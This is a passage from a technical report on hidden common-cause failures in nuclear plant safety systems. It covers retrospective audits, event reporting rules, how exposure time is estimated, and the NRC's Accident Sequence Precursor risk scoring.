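Other cases involved no calculation. At one plant, painters sprayed parts of both emergency diesel generators, which left the generators inoperable. Workers elsewhere removed fuses and did not put them back, so the valves that seal off the containment building could not open as required. At another plant, staff ran two unrelated tests at the same time, which together made both residual heat removal pumps unavailable. Each test might have been harmless if the other pump had been available.

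A test procedure can also disable every backup when staff follow it correctly. One procedure for testing a different component wrongly told staff to lock out the automatic start of both diesel generators.

The same mistake can affect more than one reactor. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Summary of Phase VIII of the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange Project* (2025) describes a two-reactor site where workers had set the safety relief valves wrongly at both reactors. An engineer's misjudgement had led to identical maintenance on all the valves, which disabled a whole group of them in each reactor.

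In the detailed part of the human error study, the analysts examined 51 events in which every component had failed. They traced 39 of them (76 per cent) mainly or entirely to procedures, and the other 12 to human actions. They had already excluded events caused by hardware or the environment, so the 76 per cent mostly reflects how they divided the blame between the written instructions and the people using them. Even that division is unclear, because human actions contributed to 14 of the 39 events they traced to procedures.

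The Nuclear Energy Agency also classes 28 of these events as having lasted more than several months, but the duration of 17 of them is unknown, and the analysts assumed it was long. The more reliable finding is that maintenance and testing errors made up a larger share of the long-lasting events than of those that lasted only minutes or hours.

### What the newer data add

The database has grown since the analysts drew up the table. The Nuclear Energy Agency's project summary lists 2,068 events as of February 2022, including 160 complete failures, in which every component failed. Chatri and colleagues count 2,197 events and 173 complete failures. Complete failures make up about 8 per cent of events in the table and in both later counts.

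According to the summary, almost 60 per cent of complete failures involve human failure, compared with 47 per cent in the human error study. Different definitions probably explain much of the difference. The study counted a failure only if two separate codes indicated human error or operation, while the summary counts inadequate procedures, insufficient maintenance and mistakes by staff or contractors.

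In the newer figures, Chatri and colleagues report about 0.010 events a year for each group of similar components, or one per century. Their totals imply one complete failure for roughly every 1,200 years of experience with a group, so a plant with 50 average groups would lose an entire group about once every 24 years. For emergency diesel generators, the rate is about one complete failure per 200 group-years. These rates include only failures that somebody found and reported, so the true rates are likely higher.

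Digital control systems are a recent addition to the database. Five of their ten recorded events were complete failures, a high share, but ten events are too few to support a general conclusion.

In some groups of events, design causes more failures than human error. The project's analysts traced nearly 60 per cent of 87 events that affected more than one reactor at a site to design. Design also caused 72 per cent of 25 events that spread from one safety system to another or could have done so. Procedures, however, were the main cause of the most severe of these. A plant that buys different pumps for two systems may still have the same type of circuit breaker in both.

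### Interrupting a repeated mistake

The human error study lists five kinds of check that can catch a mistake before it matters:

- a functional test after maintenance or calibration;
- verification by a second person using a written checklist;
- a later check by the person who did the work, also with a checklist;
- a routine inspection every shift or every day;
- an alarm or other signal that makes the mistake obvious.

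Which of these will work depends on the mistake. A second person with a checklist can catch a slip, such as a valve that somebody forgot to open, although the second operator at Cooper did not. That person will probably approve the result of a wrong procedure, because the checklist comes from the same instructions. Following the cleaning procedure more carefully would not have removed the filters from the feedwater pumps, because the procedure omitted that step.

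A functional test is more likely to catch both kinds of mistake, provided it recreates the real condition. At one plant in the Nuclear Energy Agency's testing study, the procedure for calibrating the water level instruments did not include raising and then lowering the water afterwards, so an instrument frozen at a plausible reading would have looked normal. The remedy was to add that step. For the safety valves with the wrong settings, the analysts recommended using different equipment to set the valves, so that one faulty instrument could no longer cause all of them to be set wrongly.

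Staggering the work also helps. The project summary reports on 53 events caused by plant modifications. Every component failed in 22 per cent of them, about twice the usual share. The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends that plants avoid modifying redundant trains at the same time where possible, so that testing is more likely to expose a problem before it affects every train.

The testing study describes a case where staggering the work would have helped. A plant modified check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, on both of its trains. Locking devices on the valves were later found broken or missing, and the valves did not stay closed. The analysts concluded that a test for reverse flow on the first train would have prevented the failure on the second. Delaying the second modification would have helped only if someone ran that test in between. Staggered maintenance and calibration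 also depend on running the right test between trains.

Chatri and colleagues suggest having different people work on different trains. This should help when the problem is one person's habit, misreading or badly adjusted tool. It helps less when everyone uses the same faulty procedure, though a newcomer may be more likely to question it. Chatri and colleagues add that ensuring the procedures are adequate may be equally important.

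The evidence for all these defences is weaker than the evidence for the problem, because none of the studies compares plants that used a defence with plants that did not. The analysts read the description of each event and judged what might have prevented it. This is a reasonable way to generate ideas, but it cannot show how many failures a given check would stop. In about a third of the events in the testing study, the analysts could not even identify anything that had kept the failure from becoming complete, and they acknowledge that in some cases it may have been luck.

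A correct check can also fail to change anything. At one plant in the human error study, staff closed the isolation valves on all four boron accumulators while the safety rules required the accumulators to be available. These tanks inject water containing boron into the reactor if its pressure falls too far. The plant's safety engineer had noticed the problem and advised staff to open the valves, but they had misinterpreted the rules and gave priority to repair work.

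## How a retrospective audit is carried out

The plants that followed Generic Letter 96-01 compared their circuit drawings with their test procedures. This comparison shows where a failure could stay hidden, but not whether one occurred. In a retrospective audit, engineers look for past periods when the function was missing. They decide what the function had to do, gather the records, search them for possible failures and check whether each one would have mattered. They then look for the same fault elsewhere and correct the test that missed it.

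### Deciding what counts as success

A useful definition of success covers what the equipment must deliver, how quickly, for how long and in what conditions. For Cooper's Loop A, it might be that after a small pipe break the pumps start automatically, keep running until the pressure has fallen far enough for them to inject water, and then deliver enough to cool the core. A test run of about two minutes is weak evidence that they would do this. If an auditor defined success only as "the pump starts", Loop A would pass, because its pumps ran 15 times while their bypass valves were shut.

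The definition needs numbers from the design documents, because the test procedure may omit them. In one event in the Nuclear Energy Agency's testing study, safety relief valves opened more slowly than the plant's technical specifications allowed, and the test procedure gave no limit for the opening time. At another plant, the flow meters for three emergency feedwater pumps had openings so small that they restricted the flow, and for 13 years nobody noticed that the reported flow was twice the real value. An auditor who accepted the readings would also have missed the problem.

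The definition also has to cover every state the plant can be in. Engineers at one plant changed the logic that seals off the containment building but left out a group of valves in the residual heat removal system. As a result, the plant could not have isolated the containment as required during shutdown. An audit limited to full-power operation would probably have missed the error.

### What the plant's own records can show

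Test results show when somebody last saw the equipment work. Maintenance orders show who has opened, moved or replaced it since. Design documents describe what should be there, and alarm logs sometimes contain warnings that nobody acted on. At the Clinton plant in Illinois, for example, workers lined up valves incorrectly and spilled a large amount of feedwater. According to a 1997 NRC assessment quoted by Lydell, nobody identified the spill for two shifts, although control room alarms repeatedly showed high water levels in the emergency cooling sumps.

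Any one of these records can be wrong, so auditors compare them with each other and with the equipment. Lydell lists a case from 1982 in which both trains of a containment spray system, which cools the containment building after an accident, had been unavailable for about 8,700 hours. Somebody had locked the isolation valves closed before the reactor first started up. The valve stems did not match the design drawings, so the position indicators falsely showed the valves as open.

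### American event reports

American plants must also send the NRC a licensee event report for failures above a certain level of importance. Under 10 CFR 50.73, listed in the eCFR as *Licensee event report system*, a plant has 60 days to file from the day somebody discovers the event, not the day it began. According to NRC training material, events are reported because this helps with emergency response and feeds operating experience back to the plants.

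The grounds for a report include:

- operating the plant in a way its technical specifications prohibit;
- a condition that could have prevented a system from shutting down the reactor, removing residual heat, controlling a radioactive release or limiting the consequences of an accident;
- a single cause that disabled two trains of one such system, or one train in each of several;
- a situation missing from the safety analysis that significantly degraded safety.

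The report has to describe the event in enough detail for an engineer who does not know the plant to understand it. It must give dates and approximate times, the cause of each failure if known, how the failure was discovered, what other equipment could have done the same job, and what the plant will do to prevent a repeat. It must also mention earlier similar events at the plant and give the manufacturer and model number of each failed component, which helps other plants check whether they have the same part.

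If a train of a safety system was out of action, the plant must estimate the time from the discovery of the failure until the train returned to service. This is easy to misread as the total time the train was out of action. At Cooper the estimate was less than three hours, but the valves had been shut for 129 days, which readers have to work out from the dates in the narrative.

The rule also excludes some failures that are relevant to an auditor. Plants generally have to report an event only if it occurred within three years of its discovery. If an audit shows that a system was unavailable for a month five years ago and has worked ever since, the plant does not have to file a report. Nor does a plant have to report the failure of an individual component if redundant equipment in the same system was available, unless another part of the rule applies. Cooper's closed valves affected only one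 loop, but the plant still had to report them because it had exceeded the seven-day limit in its licence. A pump that fails and returns to service within its permitted time may appear only in the plant's maintenance records.

### The international system

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) jointly run the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, through which countries exchange reports of events at their nuclear plants. According to NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), reporting is voluntary, and each of the 35 participating countries appoints a national co-ordinator who submits events that seem to be of international interest. The system holds more than 4,300 reports, and countries add about 80 a year.

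A full report contains a narrative, a safety assessment, the corrective actions, the lessons learned and, if anyone has analysed them, the root causes. Standard codes let users search for, for example, all events involving maintenance staff. Access is restricted to people in the nuclear field, which is meant to encourage operators to be frank about their mistakes. As with the common-cause database, this means outsiders cannot check the analysts' conclusions.

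### Searching and screening

A search usually starts with codes or keywords, and people then read the results and discard those that do not fit. Three published searches show how much the findings depend on these choices.

The Swedish nuclear regulator commissioned Lydell's survey after two events at Swedish plants. At Oskarshamn 2 in November 1996, both pumps of an emergency cooling system failed to start in a test. Workers had left the pumps' circuit breakers open after the annual tests, which made the pumps unavailable for 413 hours, or about 17 days. At Ringhals 4 in September 1997, staff restarting the plant discovered after 20 hours that two containment spray valves were closed. Lydell spot-checked American, Swedish and international reports for similar cases of mispositioned equipment between 1980 and 1997. The survey identified well over 300 events and documented 95. For about half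 of the 95, Lydell had not yet obtained the full American report, so many entries have no duration.

*Summary report of events related to design deficiency* (Stručić, 2017) covers weaknesses that dated from a plant's original design. Analysts from the European Commission's research centre and from French and German safety institutes searched four databases, including an American one that held over 50,000 reports. They kept 774 reports in total, choosing those with "the most valuable lessons".

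The NEA's testing study combined a search by code with a text search and suggestions from member countries. Searching by code is quick, but any mistake in assigning the codes carries over into the results. Searching the text and asking people who know the events can recover some events that the code search missed.

| Search | Records | First selection | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lydell | American, Swedish and international reports, 1980–1997 | Over 300 | 95 |
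| Stručić, international system | Events from 1990 onwards | 581 | 297 |
| Stručić, United States | Whole database, then events from 1990 onwards | 341 | 156 |
| Stručić, France | Events reported since 1973 | – | 103 |
| Stručić, Germany | Events from 1992 to 2011 | – | 218 |
| Nuclear Energy Agency | About 1,800 common-cause events | 71 | 59 |

None of these totals measures how often such failures happen. Lydell made spot checks instead of reading everything, and Stručić's team chose cases that were instructive. The European review kept nearly twice as many reports from the international system as from the American database, although the American database is more than ten times larger. A plant auditing one of its own safety functions has a narrower task and can read every relevant record, so it can also calculate rates.

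### Checking that the function would have failed

Many of the suspicious records that a search finds turn out to be harmless. For example, equipment that missed a test may still have been working. The American rule does not require a report if a test was only late and the equipment then passes it. Most of the untested circuits that led to Generic Letter 96-01 worked when tested.

The most direct check is to recreate the real demand. During a forced outage at one plant in the NEA study, staff ran a fully instrumented test of two pumps and found that neither could deliver its maximum design flow. Incorrectly set valves had been sending some of the water back through a bypass for 14 years. The pumps would have met a modest demand but not the largest one in the design.

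Some conditions cannot be recreated in a plant. At one site, the discs of motor-operated valves had more friction than their designers expected, so it was doubtful whether the valves would move against the high pressure difference of an emergency. The analysts noted that a laboratory test in those conditions would have exposed the weakness. In another case, a simulator test showed that a missing interlock could make pumps trip. At Cooper, the evidence was a calculation of how long the pumps could run without flow, so the conclusion also depended on how long the pressure would take to fall.

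Operators might also notice the failure during an accident and repair it in time. Lydell thinks emergency procedures would probably have led operators to try to restore the equipment in the surveyed events, none of which had serious consequences. An auditor should give credit for a possible repair only if the operators would have had a clear signal, enough time and access to the equipment. At Cooper, someone would have had to work out that two chained valves were shut, then reach and open them, within about an hour of a pipe breaking. At Palo Verde, the emergency procedure itself misdirected the operators.

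The result of this step is often "degraded" instead of "failed", as in about half of the events in the NEA study. Auditors therefore need to record which accidents the equipment could still have handled, as Lochbaum did for large and small pipe breaks at Cooper. They also need to examine the equipment before anyone repairs or adjusts it, because once someone moves a valve, auditors can't tell its original position by inspecting it.

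### Looking for the same fault elsewhere

Once auditors have confirmed a failure, they look for other equipment with the same problem. Engineers call this an extent-of-condition review. If a part was defective, auditors trace everything from the same manufacturer or batch. If a procedure was wrong, they check all the equipment on which workers used it. If a measuring instrument was faulty, they check everything that was adjusted with it.

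In one event in the Nuclear Energy Agency's study, a fault at one reactor prompted an inspection at its neighbour. Staff there found that three pump motors had the wrong timing relays, because someone had taken the wrong type from the store. The pilot valve with the sticky coating was found because staff heard about an event at another plant and tested the valve outside the normal schedule. They then found similar coatings on other valves that had not yet failed.

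The analysts marked 19 of the 59 events as affecting several reactors, so a review that stops at one reactor will often be too narrow. Lydell describes a reactor where a blind flange, a plate that blocks a pipe, had disabled the containment building's air monitoring system for more than 8,700 hours. Another reactor at the site had the same fault.

The review should also cover earlier events. In 1992, workers at the Zion plant in Illinois found the discharge valve of an emergency feedwater pump locked closed, and the plant had recorded a similar event in 1990. A repeat like this suggests that the first repair dealt with the valve but not with the reason it was closed.

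### Correcting the test that missed it

Repairing the equipment fixes one failure, but the next one will stay hidden in the same way unless the plant also changes the test. After the 14-year flow problem, the plant added a routine check of the valve settings. At another plant, worn coupling pins had cut off the fuel supply to both emergency diesel generators, so neither could start. The existing tests had not revealed this gradual wear, so the plant modified them to detect it.

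Auditors can judge a new test by asking whether it would have caught the old failure, and preferably by trying it on equipment with the same fault before anyone repairs it. Adding a signature to a procedure would often fail this standard, as would telling staff to be more careful, which seems to have been a common response. Lydell cites a 1994 NRC review by Israel, who found that American plants generally had not installed position markers or status alarms after such events and had tended to discipline and counsel employees.

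Lydell found that the kinds of events seen ten or more years earlier were still happening in the 1990s, and concluded that plants' root cause analyses had not been fully effective. The NEA and IAEA also noticed repeat events among the 246 reports that countries submitted between 2015 and 2017. Neither finding shows how often corrections fail, because a correction that works produces no further events to report.

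### How long the failures lasted and what revealed them

Lydell had detection times for 56 of the 95 Swedish survey events:

| Time before detection | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 hours | 26 | 46% |
| More than 24 and up to 720 hours (30 days) | 16 | 29% |
| More than 720 hours and up to a year | 9 | 16% |
| More than a year | 5 | 9% |

When staff found a failure quickly, it was usually by luck during other work inside or outside the control room, rather than through a scheduled check. The longest failure lasted about 5.2 years. It came to light in 1991, when a test at the Millstone 3 plant in Connecticut showed that relief valves in the emergency cooling system had been set to open too close to the system's normal operating pressure.

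Counting events understates the problem. The durations in Lydell's tables add up to roughly 146,000 hours. The 14 events that lasted more than 30 days account for about 96 per cent of that time, while the 26 that staff discovered within a day account for less than 0.2 per cent. Improving the detection of short failures would therefore have barely reduced the total. The total does not measure risk, because some of these hours fell while reactors were shut down, when the function may not have been needed.

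Three of the nine events in the "up to a year" row lasted about 8,700 hours, 60 hours short of a full year. That is about the interval between annual refuelling outages, when plants run tests that they cannot run at full power. One of the three was found in such a test at the Harris plant in North Carolina in 1991. Poor filling and venting during the previous outage had caused a pressure surge that disabled two relief valves.

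The NEA study recorded how people discovered each of its 59 events:

| How the event came to light | Events |
|---|---|
| Unscheduled test | 14 |
| Maintenance or a related test | 12 |
| Test during the annual overhaul | 11 |
| Test during operation | 10 |
| Walking round the plant | 4 |
| Real demand | 3 |
| Monitoring in the control room | 2 |
| No data | 3 |

Only three of these failures came to light because the plant needed the equipment. Real demands on emergency equipment are rare, so they would reveal few failures even if many existed. The 14 discoveries by unscheduled test are better evidence that looking outside the routine is worthwhile. However, that number partly reflects the study's design, because one way an event could qualify for selection was to outlast the normal test interval and be discovered by an unscheduled test.

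Stručić found that reviews had uncovered more than half of the design weaknesses in the American database. In the international database, most had come to light through events with actual consequences, and that share rose between 1990 and 2013 as the share found by surveillance and reviews fell. Stručić concludes that the United States, France and Germany have better ways of finding design weaknesses, and that some other countries may need to do more reviews.

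The advice is sensible, but the comparison does not establish it. The United States, France and Germany also send reports to the international system, so the groups being compared overlap. National co-ordinators choose what to submit, and they are more likely to see international interest in an event that damaged something than in a fault on a drawing. Countries filed 181 reports in 1990 and only 80 in 2013. If co-ordinators became more selective as the numbers fell, the share of dramatic events could have risen without plants getting worse at finding faults.

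### What can be inferred about failures still hidden

These searches miss any fault that no test, demand or review has exposed. Such faults are probably different from the ones that people have found. They last longer and are more likely to involve conditions that nobody has tried to recreate.

The cut-off date of a search makes this worse. Suppose a plant opened at the start of 1980 and developed one new fault at the start of each year. If each fault took a day to be discovered, a search at the end of 1997 would find all 18. If each took ten years, the search would find only the eight that arose from 1980 to 1987 and miss the other ten.

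Reporting rules also affect the counts. The NRC's amended rules took effect on 23 January 2001 (NRC, *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations*, 2000), so totals from before and after that date may not be comparable. An earlier NRC proposal would have dropped some of the immediate notifications that plants make about nonemergency events, which are separate from the written reports. In September 2026 the agency proposed a much broader overhaul, which would update the reporting of nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). It plans to publish the final rule on 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). If plants then record less, future auditors will have less to search, and a drop in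 reported failures will not by itself mean that fewer occurred. The NEA and IAEA similarly warn that a change in the number of reports to the international system does not indicate a change in safety.

A rise in discoveries is just as ambiguous. Fermi's staff kept finding gaps in their tests during 1994 because they kept widening the search. A plant with the same gaps would have recorded fewer of them if it had not looked.

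The average number of failures hidden at any moment is the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long they last. One new failure a month that lasts a day gives an average of 0.03 hidden failures, while one every five years that lasts ten years gives an average of two. So even if most known failures were short, most of those present today are probably long-lasting, and an auditor with limited time should concentrate on failures that could go undetected through many tests.

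Real demands provide a second kind of evidence, because they reveal a failure even when the routine test cannot. If equipment has met *n* independent demands without failing, one can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of failing is below about 3/*n*. But *n* is usually small. The pumps with the imperfect monthly test, whose average unavailability was 0.047, would still have a 38 per cent chance of meeting 20 independent demands without a failure. It would take about 62 demands to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

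Auditors can also estimate how many failures they missed by having two teams search separately, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one team finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it probably found about half of all failures, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five undiscovered.

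This works only if the teams are independent, and a shared blind spot makes the estimate too low. The four databases in Stručić's review would not qualify as independent, since countries choose which of their own events to pass on to the international system. Two teams reading the same test results would not qualify either. The misplaced containment sump sensors passed every simulated test, so both teams would have missed them and the calculation would not have revealed the omission. A better second team would work from different evidence, for example by inspecting the equipment while the first team reads the records.

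## Dating the start of a failure and measuring the risk it added

An auditor who confirms a failure usually knows when somebody found it but often has no record of when it began. The start date matters because a fault that lasts twice as long adds twice as much risk, other things being equal. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimate the start date with rules from the agency's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for judging how dangerous past reactor events were.

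### Estimating when a failure began

The estimate starts from the period *t*, which runs from the last time the equipment worked, in a test or a real demand, to when it failed or somebody discovered the fault. Depending on the probable cause, analysts count either all of *t* or half of it.

They count all of *t* if the equipment probably broke when it last ran. For example, an operator might have made a mistake while shutting down a pump after its monthly test, or a surge of water might have damaged a valve without anyone noticing. The same rule covers a defective spare part that happened to pass its first test.

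They count half of *t* if the equipment could have failed at any time since it last ran, as with corrosion or ordinary wear. The reasoning is the same as for the λ*T*/2 formula.

Analysts can count half the period only if engineers have investigated the cause thoroughly and have either ruled out a failure during the last run or worked out how the equipment failed but not when. If the cause is still unknown, analysts count the whole period. This is cautious, and a plant benefits from investigating properly, since a good explanation can nearly halve the exposure time. But the plant also has a reason to blame corrosion rather than human error when the evidence is thin.

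Analysts then add the repair time, which ends only when the equipment has passed a test and workers have removed its warning tags. They leave out the repair time in a few cases, such as when the reactor is shut down and the fault matters only at power. They may also leave it out if the repair is a long construction job, such as building a fire wall, and the plant has posted people to watch for fires in the meantime.

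Suppose a standby pump last worked 90 days ago, fails today's test and takes three days to repair. Its exposure time is 93 days if it probably broke at the end of the last test, or 48 days if it could have failed at any time since.

Neither rule suits equipment that deteriorates only while it is running. In risk models, emergency equipment usually has to run for 24 hours, so analysts count back through the running time to the point when the equipment could no longer have run that long. In the NRC's example, a machine runs for four hours a month in tests and breaks down on 30 September, after 36 hours of running since January. The last 24 of those hours were spread over six months, so the exposure time is six months plus the repair time, even though the machine passed several tests in that period. If it had run for only one hour a month and the cause was known to date from 1 January, the exposure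 time would be the full nine months.

Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes a fault at Cooper that seems to fit this rule. Workers replaced a pump on 29 July 2022 and overtightened a nut on one of its bearings. On 27 August the pump ran for about six hours before an alarm showed the bearing was too hot, and the plant returned it to service on 1 September. If the alarm marks the point of failure, and the pump had run for less than 18 hours before that day, it could not have completed a 24-hour run at any time since it was installed, so its exposure time would be 34 days.

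When equipment normally runs all the time, its failures have no hidden period to estimate, so the NRC uses an exposure time of 24 hours.

### What counts as the last success

All these rules depend on knowing when the equipment last worked, and a test that cannot reveal the fault does not show that. An analyst who counted the test runs of Cooper's Loop A pumps as successes would have dated the problem from the most recent run and missed most of the 129 days. An auditor therefore has to go back to the last test or demand that would have exposed the fault. If there has never been one, the period starts when the equipment was installed.

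Cooper's records included the date when workers closed the valves, so nobody needed to estimate it. But the right exposure time depends on what the auditor wants to know. When maintenance causes a failure, the NRC includes the time spent on the maintenance, which would move the start back to 29 September. It then excludes periods when the reactor was shut down, unless the plant's licence required the equipment to be available then. This is why the exposure time usually given for Cooper is 89 days.

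### Turning days into added risk

Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year that would damage a reactor's core. Analysts estimate it with a computer model of the plant, once with the equipment in its normal state and once with the fault. If the frequency is *F*₀ normally and *F*₁ with the fault, and the fault lasts for *D* days, the added probability of core damage is about

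(*F*₁ − *F*₀) × *D*/365.

Suppose the broken pump raises the frequency of core damage from 0.00001 to 0.00003 per year. This adds about 5.1 in a million to the probability of core damage over 93 days, and about 2.6 in a million over 48 days.

The NRC calls a fault a precursor, an event that could have been a step towards an accident, if the added probability is at least one in a million. This pump would reach that threshold after about 18 days, so it counts as a precursor under either rule. A less important pump might raise the frequency by only 0.000006 per year. The added probability would then be 1.5 in a million over 93 days and 0.8 in a million over 48, so whether the fault counted would depend on what the analyst thought had caused it.

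The calculation also depends on how badly the equipment was impaired. If the licence requires a pump to deliver 600 gallons a minute but 500 would be enough in an accident, a pump that delivers 500 does not count as failed. A diesel generator that takes 20 seconds to pick up its load instead of the required 10 may not count as failed either. A slow oil leak counts as a failure if the pump would have run out of oil before completing its required 24 hours.

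Some faults make equipment less reliable without disabling it. Analysts can represent such a fault by raising the probability of failure in the model, and the NRC tells them not to use half of *t* as well. If a crack was present for the whole 93 days and gave the pump an even chance of failing when needed, the frequency of core damage would rise by half as much as before, or 0.00001 per year, and the added probability would be about 2.5 in a million. An analyst who also cut the exposure time to 48 days would get 1.3 in a million, which is too low because the model already includes the chance that the pump would have worked. Halving the period makes sense only when the pump was certainly broken by the end but it is unclear when it broke.

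The rule is harder to defend if the crack appeared at an unknown time. Counting the whole period then probably overstates the risk somewhat, but it avoids guessing how fast the crack grew.

### Faults older than a year

The NRC usually limits the exposure time to one year, even for a design fault that has been present since construction. This makes a large difference to the oldest faults, such as the batteries in the Nuclear Energy Agency's testing study that were too weak for more than 24 years. The effect on a fault that adds 0.00002 per year to the core damage frequency would be:

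| Duration of the fault | Added probability with the one-year limit | Added probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 5.1 in a million | 5.1 in a million |
| 1 year | 20 in a million | 20 in a million |
| 5 years | 20 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 24 years | 20 in a million | 480 in a million |

The handbook describes one year as the baseline for the calculation but gives no reason for the limit. One advantage is that a score for exactly one year equals the yearly increase in core damage frequency, so analysts can compare how dangerous two old faults were while they lasted. They also don't have to reconstruct the state of the rest of the plant 20 years ago.

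But a plant that takes 20 years to find a fault gets the same score as one that takes a year, and retrospective audits exist largely to find the 20-year faults. The NRC tells analysts to report a longer duration as a qualitative factor, particularly if the agency is using the analysis to make a decision. Decision-makers then see the duration but must judge for themselves how much weight to give it. An auditor can easily report both the capped and uncapped figures, since the second takes only a multiplication, and can warn that it assumes the plant's risk was otherwise constant.

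### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

The NRC has used calculations like these to score events across the American industry for more than 40 years. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the idea to a review of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report that used models to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. In 1978 the reviewers, known as the Lewis committee, recommended that the agency apply the same kind of analysis to real events that might have led to an accident. After Three Mile Island, a special inquiry also called for the systematic study of operating experience, and the NRC set up the programme in response.

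The reviewers had in mind events like the one at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977, which the programme later scored. A relief valve there opened nine times and then stuck open. The accident at Three Mile Island eighteen months later also involved a stuck relief valve.

The programme has identified more than 900 precursors, the earliest from 1969. They include hidden faults, which the NRC calls degraded conditions, and events that upset the plant, such as an unplanned shutdown or a loss of power from the grid. Analysts score a degraded condition by how much it added to the probability of core damage. For an event that upset the plant, they calculate the probability of core damage given that the event happened, so duration does not affect the score in the same way. The threshold for these events is also one in a million, or the plant's probability of core damage from a serious but simple loss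 of normal cooling, whichever is higher.

Idaho National Laboratory screens event reports for the NRC and discards about 85 per cent before any detailed analysis. An analyst then checks the rest, and can often rule an event out with a deliberately pessimistic calculation. For the events that remain, analysts change the plant's model to match what happened, consider whether the operators could have recovered the equipment, and test how much the result depends on their assumptions.

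If inspectors have already assessed a fault caused by a mistake at the plant, the programme can use their colour rating instead of doing a new calculation. Green, the rating for both violations at Cooper, corresponds to less than one in a million. White covers 1 to 10 in a million, Yellow 10 to 100 in a million, and Red anything higher. The NRC reports events to Congress as significant precursors if they score at least one in a thousand.

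Only four events since 1990 have reached that level, the latest in 2002. The two with the highest scores, both six in a thousand, were hidden faults. One was the set of problems at Davis-Besse that included the cavity in the reactor's lid. The other was the Harris plant fault that Lydell included in the Swedish survey. For a whole refuelling cycle, damaged relief valves and a drain line at Harris would have diverted much of the emergency cooling water away from the reactor.

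### When two failures overlap

Inspectors rate each mistake separately. If a mistake disabled one train and the other was out for unrelated maintenance, they do not specifically count the time when both were unavailable. The precursor programme was designed to include that time, which can change the result greatly.

Suppose an emergency diesel generator is broken for 15 days, and workers take the other generator out for maintenance for seven of those days. Losing one generator might raise the core damage frequency by 0.00002 per year, and losing both by 0.001 per year. The eight days with one generator out of service would add about 0.4 in a million to the probability of core damage, and the seven days with both out would add about 19 in a million, so nearly all the added risk comes from the overlap. At Cooper, the roughly 72 hours when both loops may have been unavailable could also account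 for most of the added risk, depending on how much the plant's other systems could have done.

Counting overlapping outages is difficult because the models already assume that equipment is sometimes out for maintenance. In an example from the NRC, the model uses a 1.48 per cent chance that each generator is out, or about 32 hours in three months. If the second generator was out for 15 hours while the first was broken, the model already covers the overlap, so adding it would count those hours twice.

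In the 15-day case, the model assumes only about five hours of maintenance, so the actual seven days need a separate calculation. The NRC's document gives 2.5 hours because it multiplies by seven days instead of 15, but the conclusion is the same. To avoid double counting, analysts split the period in two and set the second generator as available in one part and unavailable in the other.

Analysts find most overlaps by reading the plant's other event reports, and they look back no further than a year, so they could miss an overlap that occurred early in a fault that lasted longer than that. If a later report reveals an overlap, they don't redo the finished analysis, but they can account for the overlap when they assess the later report.

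### Hidden faults in the recent scores

In 2024 the NRC received 165 event reports and analysed 24 of them as potential precursors. Hunter lists ten precursors for the year, including one fault for which the plant had filed no event report. Eight were degraded conditions, and the other two were events that disrupted plant operation. Two of the ten results were still preliminary.

Five of the eight degraded conditions had exposure times between 92 and 96 days, and two had exposure times of 195 and 274 days. The last, a faulty relief valve at the South Texas plant, had an exposure time of one year. That is also the usual maximum, so the valve may have been faulty for longer.

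By contrast, a short failure can add very little risk even if it disables a whole function. In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed the wrong valve while one train of the residual heat removal system was out for maintenance. This left neither train available, but the operator reopened the valve four minutes later. Even if the error had raised the core damage frequency to one in a hundred per year, four minutes would have added less than one in ten million to the probability of core damage.

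The programme identified 74 precursors of all kinds between 2015 and 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. The rate of degraded conditions showed no statistically significant trend over the decade (*p* = 0.8). If the true rate had been constant, a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 80 per cent of the time.

Emergency diesel generators are a possible exception. They were involved in 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, tying the record set in 1990–1992, but the trend over the full decade was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

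Hidden faults made up most of the precursors in 2024, but they accounted for much less of the risk over the decade. Two losses of grid power contributed about 65 per cent of the decade's total risk, and the other 72 precursors contributed the rest. A plant that loses grid power depends on its diesel generators, so a hidden generator fault adds risk mainly because the grid might fail before anyone finds the fault.

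### How far to trust the scores

The NRC acknowledges that some weaknesses in the programme make it hard to compare periods. Until 1992, analysts used simplified calculations that may have overstated the risk of some events. The agency thinks these gave reasonable estimates most of the time, and has since replaced them with a model of each plant. Analysts in the early decades also usually discarded failures that left a backup working. Later experience showed that the risk from losing a single train can exceed the threshold, so the early counts are probably too low. Adding the missing failures would make the long-term fall in precursors steeper, while correcting the overstated risks would make it shallower.

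The models also cover more hazards than they used to. Analysts have included earthquakes in every assessment of a degraded condition since 2018 and high winds since 2020, so a fault that scored just under one in a million in 2015 might exceed the threshold today. Most models still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant. The NRC has analysts consult other studies of the plant and judge whether these hazards would push a fault over the threshold, which is better than ignoring them but usually doesn't produce a number.

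A more basic limitation is that the programme can score only the failures it learns about. Analysts partly make up for unreported single-train failures by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional risk specialists. The supply of event reports has also shrunk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) put the number fully reviewed each year at 300 to 400, and the 2024 version put it at 100 to 200.

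For these reasons, Hunter seems too confident in taking the absence of any rising trend as a sign that the plants' risk management and the agency's oversight remain effective. With only about seven precursors a year, a real increase could easily go undetected, and the statistical test did not flag diesel generators even when their three-year total tied the record. The one significant trend, a fall in precursors at boiling water reactors, is also weak evidence because Hunter tested nine groups. If the tests were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one significant trend even if nothing had changed. The NRC is more careful in its programme description, where it says that precursor data should be only one input to any conclusion about safety trends.

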